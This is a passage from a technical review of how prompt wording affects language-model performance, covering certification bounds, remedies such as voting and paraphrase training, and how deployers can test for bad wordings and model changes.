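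The order-statistic, Prompt Risk Control and BEAVER bounds hold without any assumption about the shape of the tail, but extreme-value forecasts depend on an assumed shape and carry no guarantee. If one wording in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 wordings would miss it 90% of the time, and no curve through the ten highest scores could then reveal it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, and some of the tails they plotted did not follow the expected line.

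An unreliable judge weakens these guarantees. If the judge misses a fifth of failures at random, a certified failure rate of 5% means a true rate of up to 6.25%. If it misses every failure of one kind, no correction can recover them. False alarms matter more when the harm is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate is eleven times too high. Importance sampling doesn't fix this, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer, including the false alarms.

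### Certificates for paraphrases

Of several 2026 methods that deal with rewording directly, *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to a guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method scores how badly each candidate answer fits a question. It then sets a threshold so that the right answer scores below it on 90% of a set of calibration questions with known answers, with a small correction for the number of questions. For a new question, it keeps every candidate that scores below the threshold.

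An ordinary conformal set can change when the question's wording changes. Xin and colleagues score each option on several paraphrases of the question, then use the average, a weighted average or the worst score. They get the probabilities from a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks with six options per question, this gave sets up to two to four times smaller than methods based on the model's raw probabilities, mostly because of the classifier. The sets generally contained the right answer at close to the target rate.

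The guarantee carries over easily if the tester rewords the calibration questions in the same way as the new ones. If only the new questions have been reworded, the guarantee also requires distributional closedness, which means that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same mix of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This seems unlikely to hold exactly, since a paraphrase usually keeps some words from the text it starts with. Xin and colleagues also bound how much the guarantee weakens when the condition fails, and they provide a test for the condition.

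The 90% is an average over questions, so the rate can be much lower for some questions or wordings. The method doesn't improve the model's answer under a bad wording. At best, the user can tell from a larger set that the model is unsure. Open-ended requests also have no list of options to choose from.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, certifies embeddings, the vectors that a search system uses to find documents related to a query. The certificate bounds how far the vector moves over a finite list of rewordings that the tester has declared equivalent. It is useful only if harmless rewordings move the vector less than significant edits do, which was true for 98–100% of long passages but only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries. Many users type short text, and the certificate doesn't cover rewordings that aren't on the list.

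Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, give certificates for random changes such as typos, markup and different layouts. Their bound on how far a model's internal output can move has two parts, the average shift that the changes cause and the random scatter around it. The bound assumes that a specified random process generates the changes. Their experiments cover classification tasks in which the first token gives the answer, and do not include fluent rewording of a whole request.

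Randomised smoothing, an older approach, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The combined answer is more stable, but it requires many runs for every request and cannot be more accurate than the model typically is on the altered copies.

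## What raises worst-case performance, and what does it cost?

Nobody can yet predict which wordings of a request will produce poor answers, so a remedy has to work for any wording. Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on the Llama-2 models. In self-refinement, the model rewrites the request in a form meant to suit it better, then answers that version. In voting, the model gives one answer based on all eleven wordings. Swarm distillation trains the model further so that different wordings lead to the same answer.

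| Model | Remedy | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| | Self-refinement | 1.05 | 9.48 | 27.38 |
| | Distillation | 3.89 | 19.31 | 40.27 |
| | Voting | 22.35 | 22.35 | 22.35 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| | Self-refinement | 1.32 | 10.82 | 31.40 |
| | Distillation | 5.99 | 22.09 | 47.78 |
| | Voting | 17.26 | 17.26 | 17.26 |
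| Llama-2-70B | None | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |
| | Self-refinement | 1.02 | 15.65 | 49.80 |
| | Distillation | 7.99 | 26.44 | 50.15 |
| | Voting | 31.36 | 31.36 | 31.36 |

Self-refinement lowered every score and cut Llama-2-70B's average by 13.53 points. A gain was unlikely, because these models had shown almost no ability to pick which of two wordings would give better results. But random rewording would have left the average about the same, so the rewrites must have been worse than ordinary paraphrases, perhaps because they dropped details the answer needed.

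Swarm distillation requires no correct answers for training. Cao and colleagues paraphrased 10,000 prompts from an existing instruction data set and used the model's own answer to one wording as the training target for another. They stopped training when the probabilities of a given answer under different wordings stopped converging and began to diverge. The standard deviation across wordings fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points, but the average score also fell, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. The worst score rose only for the 13B model, by 1.16 points. The spread narrowed mainly because the best scores fell by 3 to 5 points. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own answers.

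### A fairer test of voting

Voting works one token at a time. If X is the set of wordings, the model chooses each token from the average of the probabilities it would assign under each wording:

`P(next token | X, answer so far) = average over x in X of P(next token | x, answer so far)`

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, 60% and 20% as the first word under three wordings of a yes-or-no question. The average is 57%, so the answer probably begins with "Yes". The model then continues from that word under all three wordings.

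For Llama-2-70B, the voted answer scored 31.36, which is 21.98 points above the worst wording. This comparison favours voting because the baseline is the lowest of eleven scores. A randomly chosen wording would score 29.18 on average, which is already 19.80 points above the worst.

The average is a better baseline for judging voting. Voting beat it by 2.83 points for the 7B model and 2.18 for the 70B model, but fell 6.71 points short for the 13B model. For all three models, voting scored lower than using the original wording alone.

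In real use, a person types one wording and the system has to write the other ten itself, so a different starting wording would lead to different paraphrases and a different voted answer. A fair test would start from each of the eleven wordings, have the system write ten new paraphrases, vote over each set, and take the lowest of the eleven voted scores. It would compare that score with the lowest from eleven ordinary answers, so that noise from repeated runs affects both. If voting halved the spread of Llama-2-70B's scores, its lowest voted score would be about 21, well above 9.38 but well below 31.36.

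A tester could run a smaller version of the test on the existing data by splitting the eleven wordings into three groups, voting within each group and taking the lowest of the three results. For Llama-2-70B, that result would have to exceed 17.48, the average lowest score among three single wordings, to show an improvement. Cao and colleagues report neither test.

### Paying for more calls

Voting over eleven wordings takes about eleven times as much computation as a single answer, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. It also requires the model's full next-token probabilities, which rules out most closed models. Pooling finished answers does not require those probabilities. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists methods that pool repeated answers to one prompt and others that pool answers to several prompts.

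The choice matters for the worst case. If a system averages n answers, the remaining variance between users who started from different wordings is

`n answers to one wording: V_wording + V_repeat / n`

`one answer to each of n wordings: (V_wording + V_repeat) / n`

Repeating a prompt with the same wording averages out random variation in the answers but not the effect of the wording. Taking a majority vote over the repeats can lower the accuracy of a bad wording. Suppose a yes-or-no question gets the right answer 80% of the time under eight wordings and 30% of the time under three others. If a user asks one of the three bad wordings eleven times, the majority answer will be right only 8% of the time. If the user instead asks each of the eleven wordings once, the majority answer will be right 90% of the time.

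*Same Question, Different Words* tested several such methods on RobustAlpacaEval alongside training methods. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and GPT-4's answer to the original wording as the reference.

| Method | Model calls per answer | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1.44 | 15.39 | 47.24 |
| Fine-tuning with added paraphrases | 1 | 1.77 | 13.75 | 39.78 |
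| Training for consistency between paraphrases | 1 | 3.09 | 11.64 | 37.76 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1 | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 |
| Self-refinement | 2 | 1.00 | 6.74 | 28.82 |
| Four drafts, then the model picks one | 5 | 1.01 | 15.22 | 45.91 |
| Two layers of four models that read earlier drafts | 8 | 0.00 | 12.19 | 40.33 |

None of the methods with extra calls raised the worst score on this model, but picking among four drafts raised it from 0.01 to 1.85 on Mistral-7B and from 0.04 to 1.77 on Llama-2-13B. All four drafts answered the same wording, so picking among them couldn't help when that wording misled every draft. Chain-of-thought, which lengthens the reasoning within a single call, only slightly reduced the harm from damaged prompts in tests by Romanou and colleagues.

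A useful control for all these methods would be a system that randomly rewords each request once and answers the new version, which takes two model calls. If its paraphrases covered the same range whatever the user typed, every starting wording would have the same expected score, the average, which is 29.18 for Llama-2-70B. Individual answers would vary as much as before, but a user who got a bad wording could try again and draw a new one.

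Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, use a similar lottery over system prompts to make creative writing more varied:

`P(answer y | request x) = (1/K) · Σ P(y | system prompt k, x)`

This formula averages over whole answers, so each reply comes from one prompt, whereas voting mixes the prompts at every token. On a scale of 1 to 5, diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 and quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. The method picks prompts that produce different behaviour, so this drop is weak evidence of how much quality would fall if the prompt were chosen at random from equivalent wordings.

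### Training against a simulated paraphrase

Extra training costs money once and adds nothing to the price of each answer. Latent adversarial paraphrasing, the method that *Same Question, Different Words* proposes, never writes a paraphrase. It adds a vector δ to the model's hidden states at one layer, as a stand-in for a reworded request, and alternates between two steps. Here J is the loss on a known good answer, J_0 is its value without the added vector, J_δ is its value with the vector, and θ stands for the model's weights:

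`inner step: make ‖δ‖ as large as possible while |J_δ − J_0| ≤ ε`

`outer step: change θ to reduce J_δ`

The inner step relies on the finding that the worst paraphrases tend to lie far from the original in the hidden states. It rules out any change that raises the loss by more than ε. This limit is meant to preserve the meaning, on the theory that a faithful paraphrase seldom changes the loss much. Because of the limit, the search looks for the most distant change rather than the most harmful one.

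The worst score rose by 0.55 points for Llama-3-8B, 1.58 for Mistral-7B and 3.97 for Llama-2-13B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are very small, because changing one request from a certain loss to a certain win adds 1 point for the first two models, which answered 100 requests, and 2.5 points for Llama-2-13B, which answered only 40. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the method's worst score for Llama-3-8B was 4.98 instead of 1.99, a difference about five times the gain claimed for that model.

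In one follow-up, latent adversarial paraphrasing widened the gap between the best and worst wordings. After a further round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the best score was 71.20 with the method and 60.95 without it, and the worst score was 5.12 with it and 4.83 without. The average rose by about 7 points, so users would still benefit. The model had not trained on any paraphrases, so those in the benchmark were new to it. All the models date from 2023 and 2024.

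*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. Unlike the inner step above, its adversary searches for harmful changes, shifting the numerical representation of the instruction a limited distance in the direction that lowers the model's expected reward. A consistency term then pulls the model's behaviour back towards its behaviour on the clean prompt.

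Two other training methods target worst cases other than the worst wording of a prompt. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give more weight during reinforcement learning to the stretches of an answer where the model's loss is high. Accuracy was 4.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 2.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench than with the same training without reweighting, but this doesn't show whether performance on the worst wording improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, reward passages of reasoning that recur only in correct solutions and penalise those that recur only in wrong ones. They report a better worst result among repeated samples of the same prompt, but did not test the effect of wording.

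### Training on many wordings

The simplest way to raise worst-case performance through training is to show the model each task in many wordings. In *PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten commercial language models write about 450 instructions for each task and held out 50 of them for testing. They trained the model on a randomly chosen instruction for a few steps, then picked another at random. They used the ordinary training objective, which makes the correct answer more probable.

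*PAFT* trained Llama-3-8B on five sets of reasoning and reading questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, its accuracy across 50 unseen instructions averaged 89.33%, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The best alternative, training with a single instruction chosen by a search program, averaged 83.52%, with a standard deviation of 2.23. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the worst of the 50 instructions would score near 88% for *PAFT* and 78% for the alternative, and the best near 91% and 89%. The method therefore seems to raise the worst score by about 10 points without lowering the best.

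Wei and colleagues don't report a minimum score, but they report the share of unseen instructions that passed a threshold. All 50 passed on PIQA (threshold 85%), HellaSwag (90%) and Winogrande (80%), and 73% passed on the harder of two reading tests. They also report that one baseline averaged 92.35% on HellaSwag with no instruction above 90%, which is impossible. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so training instructions.

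This is the strongest evidence that training can raise worst-case performance, but its scope is narrow. The model was trained on labelled examples of the same task it was tested on. The test instructions were new, but the same ten models wrote them by the same procedure as the training instructions, so they didn't introduce a new kind of wording. Only the task-level instruction changed, whereas a user's whole request would vary.

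*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* observes that work of this type doesn't examine how to arrange the wordings once a developer has collected them. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of arranging them under harder conditions. They trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others with tasks the models had not been trained on. The human-written templates vary the wording, the framing and the order of the options. The table gives the ROUGE-L score under the worst and the best template for each test set, averaged over the 11 sets. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

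| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per data set | 0.308–0.618 | 0.210–0.629 | 0.416–0.753 | 0.519–0.730 |
| Many templates, one per batch | 0.449–0.648 | 0.363–0.634 | 0.462–0.760 | 0.493–0.723 |
| Many templates, all in one batch | 0.452–0.627 | 0.379–0.608 | 0.467–0.758 | 0.464–0.726 |
| Consistency loss (PPCL) | 0.368–0.605 | 0.316–0.639 | 0.480–0.751 | 0.470–0.741 |
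| Contrastive loss (CoIN) | 0.392–0.607 | 0.302–0.613 | 0.480–0.774 | 0.530–0.720 |

A batch is the group of examples a model learns from in one update. With one template per batch, the worst score rose by about 0.15 for the two small models and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B, while the best score stayed level or rose slightly. The worst score fell for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting all the templates for an example into one batch gave the small models the narrowest spread, but mostly by lowering the best score compared with one template per batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that different templates pushed 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions, so their effects partly cancel out in a mixed batch.

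Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst template fell from about 56% of the average score to about 40% at most. Part of that improvement came from the extra training that many templates involve. Training Qwen3-0.6B on single templates for five times as long raised its worst score from 0.308 to 0.354.

The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. When the researchers only checked which answer option the model assigned the highest probability, training with one template per batch raised the worst accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.5 points and did not raise that of Qwen3-0.6B. The training may therefore have taught the small models to answer in the expected form under more templates, rather than to understand more of them. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer the overlap score because users receive written answers, and an answer in an unusable form is a real failure. But a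 better answer parser might fix such failures with less computation than the roughly 2,800 GPU hours their study used.

### Training for consistency

PPCL in the table stands for prompt perturbation consistency learning. It trains on two wordings of the same example and adds a penalty for giving different output probabilities under them:

`loss = λ₁ · loss(original) + λ₂ · loss(paraphrase) + λ₃ · JSD`

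The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two probability distributions are identical. CoIN instead pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things.

Neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably beat plain training on many templates. PPCL gave the Llama models the lowest divergence between templates on the kinds of task they were trained on, but lost that advantage on new tasks. CoIN strongly separated prompts by meaning when the hidden state included the correct answer, as in training, but barely separated them at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply. Other versions might do better, since Sadrieh and Štefánik tested only one method of each type, did little tuning of the penalties, and used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

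In *Same Question, Different Words*, training Llama-3-8B for consistency across wordings gave it the highest worst score in the comparison, 3.09, but lowered its best score by 9 points and its average by almost 4. A user choosing a wording at random would therefore get a lower score on average.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the general objective, for a prompt x and two variations τ₁ and τ₂, as

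`loss = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]`

where f is some feature of the model's output or internal state and d is a distance. Nothing in this formula refers to a correct answer, so a model can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer every time. The title adds a broader warning, that such training can fix unwanted behaviour in place. PPCL reduces the danger by keeping the loss on correct answers. Swarm distillation has no such anchor.

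Earlier versions of consistency training match output tokens or hidden states. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds methods that match attention patterns and the activations inside a model's layers. It applies them to problems such as manipulative framing, where a model should ignore the added text, but not to the quality of answers to paraphrased requests.

### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

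*Hallucination-R1* trains a small model to write paraphrases that make another model fail. In the first stage, the small model is rewarded for paraphrases that keep the original meaning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, and that differ from one another. In the second stage, it is rewarded only if the paraphrase also makes a question-answering model answer incorrectly. A paraphrase that changes the meaning receives no reward in either stage.

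The resulting paraphrases also caused errors in models that played no part in the training. Among SimpleQuestions questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, one paraphrase produced a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so for 26.0% of the questions. The rates were 40.1% and 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model the paraphrase writer had trained against.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. To test the fine-tuned model, they had four other models or versions, including DeepSeek-V3, write eight paraphrases of each question. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, which don't share the writer's style.

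| Test | Right on every paraphrase | Right on average | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, before | 5.72% | 21.59% | 42.03% |
| SimpleQuestions, after | 18.33% | 26.26% | 35.96% |
| PopQA, before | 6.09% | 15.90% | 26.47% |
| PopQA, after | 10.62% | 17.88% | 24.49% |

The first and last columns show the case-level worst and best performance. The worst rose and the best fell on both data sets, with paraphrases from all four writers. The fall in the best overstates the loss, because the best also counts lucky guesses.

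The PopQA result is more reliable because the training data came from SimpleQuestions. The gain on PopQA was 3.3 to 4.5 points, depending on the paraphraser, so the training carried over to other questions and other paraphrasers. However, the study has no control model trained on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions alone, so the error-causing paraphrases may have contributed nothing to the gain. The test also covers only short factual questions and one 8-billion-parameter model, and the paper calls the fine-tuning experiment preliminary.

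### Searching for a sturdier prompt

A company that can't retrain its model can still look for a better system prompt. "Worst case" in this work often refers to the inputs and not to the wording. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, searches for the instruction v with the best score on the least favourable distribution Q of test items, within a set U of distributions close to the one at hand:

`max over v of min over Q in U of E_Q[ score(v) ]`

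Adding the worst-case step to the search raised average accuracy across 32 simple tasks from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, fell on six and stayed the same on eight. The abstract reports a rise from 61.3% to between 85% and 90% in rewriting sentences formally, but the paper's full list of tasks gives only 63% to 68%. The experiments used ChatGPT and Vicuna, which are obsolete, and did not test paraphrases of the chosen instructions. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a related method that uses unlabelled examples from a second group of inputs to improve the score of the worst-off group.

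Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, do search over wordings. They look for the prompt p whose worst paraphrase does the least badly, where B(p) is the set of paraphrases close to p and L is the average loss over a set of questions:

`min over p of max over p′ in B(p) of L(p′)`

In each round, a language model writes several paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program finds the worst-performing one. A second model sees the current prompt and that paraphrase and proposes improvements. The program tests paraphrases of every proposal and keeps the proposal whose worst paraphrase performs best, provided that its worst paraphrase also beats the old worst paraphrase on separate questions. Wan and colleagues report that the resulting prompts lose less accuracy when paraphrased than prompts chosen for accuracy alone.

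The search works through any model's ordinary interface, but it takes many calls. With ten candidates, ten paraphrases of each and 50 questions, one round of selection needs 5,000 answers. Like other prompt searches, it can't help someone with a single request.

Even a company may gain less than the formula suggests, because it will use one fixed prompt and nobody will type paraphrases of it. A prompt whose paraphrases also score well is less likely to have been chosen by luck, and an employee can edit it later with less risk. But the search doesn't address variation in how customers word their messages.

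## How should a deployer test for bad wordings?

None of these remedies removes bad wordings altogether, so a company that builds a product on a language model still has to find out how often customers will get a poor answer because of their phrasing. How it should test depends mostly on how much harm a bad answer could do.

### Which score to aim for

Average performance across wordings is the right target when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and correct. If a tool that suggests email subject lines produces a dull one, the user ignores it or asks again. The average should weight each wording by how often customers use it.

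The worst wording matters more when one failure can do lasting harm and nobody checks the answer first. This is often true of agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and also tested five paraphrases of each task. They left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They also say that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if it works without review.

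The lowest score is a poor number to track, though, because it falls as the tester adds wordings. In the earlier example, where every wording succeeds 80% of the time and gets 20 runs, the lowest measured score averages 65% with eleven wordings and would average 56% with a hundred. The 10th percentile, the score that nine wordings in ten reach or beat, is about 70% in both tests. A low percentile is therefore the better target when a company has many customers and wants to cover nearly all of them and compare releases.

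The 10th percentile puts no limit on how bad the results below it can be. If all the failures affect speakers of a dialect who make up 5% of customers, the 10th percentile may not move. The company should also score such groups separately and count severe failures one by one.

### Splitting 6,000 model calls

Suppose the company can afford 6,000 model calls. It can spend them on R requests, W wordings of each request and K runs of each wording. If the requests are independent, the variance of the measured average is

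`V_request / R + V_wording / (R · W) + V_repeat / (R · W · K)`

For this example, assume that answers are right 80% of the time on average, and that success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points between requests and 10 points between wordings of one request. The variances between requests, between wordings and between runs of one wording are then 0.04, 0.01 and 0.11. Assume also that the tester flags a wording as bad if at most half of its runs succeed.

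| | Wide split | Mixed split | Deep split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests × wordings × runs | 600 × 10 × 1 | 100 × 12 × 5 | 20 × 15 × 20 |
| 95% margin on the average | ±1.8 points | ±4.0 points | ±8.9 points |
| Chance of including a problem that affects 1 request in 100 | 99.8% | 63% | 18% |
| Chance of flagging a wording that succeeds 40% of the time | 60% | 68% | 87% |
| Chance of wrongly flagging one that succeeds 80% of the time | 20% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
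| Case-level worst if every wording succeeded 80% of the time | 11% | 49% | 64% |

The wide split gives a good average and covers many topics, but it can't show which wordings are bad, because a fifth of sound wordings would also fail their only run. The deep split identifies bad wordings reliably, but only for 20 requests. The mixed split would wrongly flag about 70 of its 1,200 wordings if all of them were sound.

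Testing in two stages usually works better. The company could write each of 400 requests in ten wordings and run every wording once, which takes 4,000 calls. It could then pick 100 wordings that failed even though most other wordings of the same request succeeded, and use the remaining 2,000 calls to run each of them 20 more times. Only the new runs should count towards a wording's score, because the tester chose these wordings for failing in the first stage.

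Repeating a question in the same wording is a poor use of money if the company only wants to measure average performance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a test on MMLU questions in which asking each question three times in one wording gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the money on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out.

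The same paper shows that deployers may need to spend part of their testing budget on grading. When three judge models rated the safety of 141 answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but another 12.4% came from the wording affecting each judge's ratings differently. Using three judges and three judging prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

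The requests also have to be truly different from one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much a small model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the shared templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

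Qiu also found that this loss of precision could be predicted from a pilot. Using data from 15 other source questions, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates, and the measured ratio was 3.52. A company can make the same estimate from an earlier model's results. On a coding benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical ratio for 119 others to within 3% in most of the designs tested.

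A pilot should also measure how much results vary when the same prompt is run again, using the model that the company plans to release. Haase and colleagues found that the risk of relying on one run differs between models. It was high for Grok 4.1, whose rank could change from one sample to the next.

### Failures that a few runs miss

A prompt that fails 2% of the time passes five runs in a row 90% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a short test misses and tried to predict which prompts those failures come from. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two small open models, then ran every prompt 150 times in a separate test.

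| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Clean in 5 runs, failed in the 150-run test | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

The average hardly moved because five runs of 5,694 prompts already give more than 28,000 answers, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

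To predict the hidden failures, the researchers described each prompt by an embedding of its meaning and 35 simple text measures, such as length and readability. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on the results of the five-run test. The model never scored a prompt after training on others with the same intent. The researchers then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs by their predicted risk of failure.

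For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking held 201 of the 790 hidden failures (25.4%), while a random tenth would hold about 79. Following up on the 493 prompts in the top tenth takes about 74,000 runs, compared with 738,000 for all the clean prompts. The table shows how many times more hidden failures each method found than random choice did with the same follow-up budget.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
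|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |

A company can get most of the benefit without training anything, by rerunning the prompts most similar to those that have already failed. But three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of prompts by risk score, so a prompt with a low score can still fail.

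GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. One of the researchers marked 200 of them without seeing its labels and agreed with it on 80.0%. About a fifth of the answers that the judge flagged as failures were acceptable to the researcher. These false alarms matter more here than they would in an average, because a prompt counts as failing if even one of its 150 answers is flagged. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 at random, 14% of harmless prompts would seem to fail. The decision trees also learned from these labels, so part of their success may come from predicting the judge's mistakes.

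The study compares prompts that ask for different things, so it is a case of pooled prediction. It can help a company decide which requests to test more, but it has not been shown to find the worst of several wordings of one request.

### Passing a threshold under several wordings

Many companies will set a minimum score and check whether a model passes. Hu and Ramachandran (*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, 2026) did this for seven open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four small jobs inside an agent, such as choosing a tool or approving a shell command. They took each threshold from a simple program that a developer could use instead, and fixed it before testing. A model passed only if its confidence bound, not just its measured score, cleared the threshold.

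They ran every combination of model and job under the original prompt and three neutral paraphrases. All 112 configurations failed, but some scores changed greatly with the wording.

| Job | Model | Range over four wordings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right tool | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.1–91.3% | at least 91.3% |
| Finding relevant memories | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4–49.8% | at least 47.9% |
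| Finding relevant memories | Qwen3-4B | 42.8–48.8% | at least 47.9% |
| Approving dangerous commands | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2–100% | at most 16.7% |

In the first three rows, the best wording's score reached the threshold but its confidence bound did not. A developer who tried four prompts and kept the highest score would have passed all three models. Qwen3-0.6B looked very safe under the original prompt because it approved almost nothing, failing to approve even 97% of the safe commands. It approved every dangerous command under two of the paraphrases.

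Most configurations missed their thresholds by a wide margin, so the unchanged verdict is weak evidence about a model that is close to passing. Such a model could easily pass under some wordings and fail under others. The company should decide beforehand whether the model must pass under all of them. That requirement would be strict, because a model with a 90% chance of passing under each of four wordings would pass all four only 66% of the time if the results were independent.

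### When the model changes

A company that rents a model can't keep it forever. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 models on December 11, 2026, and gives at least six months' notice for most models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and promises at least 60 days' notice. That can leave little time to switch. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio reports that its first move to a new model took a couple of months, and that a set procedure with a test suite cut this to a couple of weeks.

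Old test results don't carry over to a new model, because models share few of their bad wordings. An upgrade can also break requests that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in the five main updates, but on a set of short programming problems, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old one had solved, depending on the update.

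Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicted which answers would break. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight. They ran each problem once in one wording, so some of the broken answers might have flipped with any small change.

Providers give mixed advice about keeping old prompts. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, which describes it as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises developers to reset their instructions about length and delete those that tell the model to check its work.

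Testing the new model may also require more repeats, because Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API and testers can no longer ask for near-greedy answers.

A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured at 1.18 in May with a dated version of GPT-4o was exactly zero in all eight repeats in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but this is one case, and a fault in the researchers' own software could produce the same result. Running a short test every week or two would catch a change of that size.

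*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of high-value tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt template or the collection of documents changes. A fixed set gradually becomes a poor sample, because developers adjust the prompt until it passes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, therefore pairs it with a fresh set of requests. It measures the change between two versions as

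`D = P( outcome under old version ≠ outcome under new version )`

where the outcome is a type, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D needs a baseline. If two runs of the old version already disagree on 6% of requests, a D of 8% is weak evidence of a change. D also misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so the company has to score correctness separately.

### Once real users arrive

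Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of a few thousand calls, so the deployer has to keep looking for them after release.

For each request, the company should record the full text the model received, including the system prompt and any added documents, because it can't rerun a failure without that text. It should also record the model version, the settings, the answer and whether its software could read the answer. These logs may contain private information, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

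A company can spot some useful signs of a bad wording without marking answers, such as a customer rephrasing a request, abandoning the task or asking for a person. A rephrased request also gives the company two real wordings of what may be one need. Running both 20 times would show whether the first wording was bad or the model's first answer was bad by chance. Rephrased requests often add a fact, so a person should check for that first.

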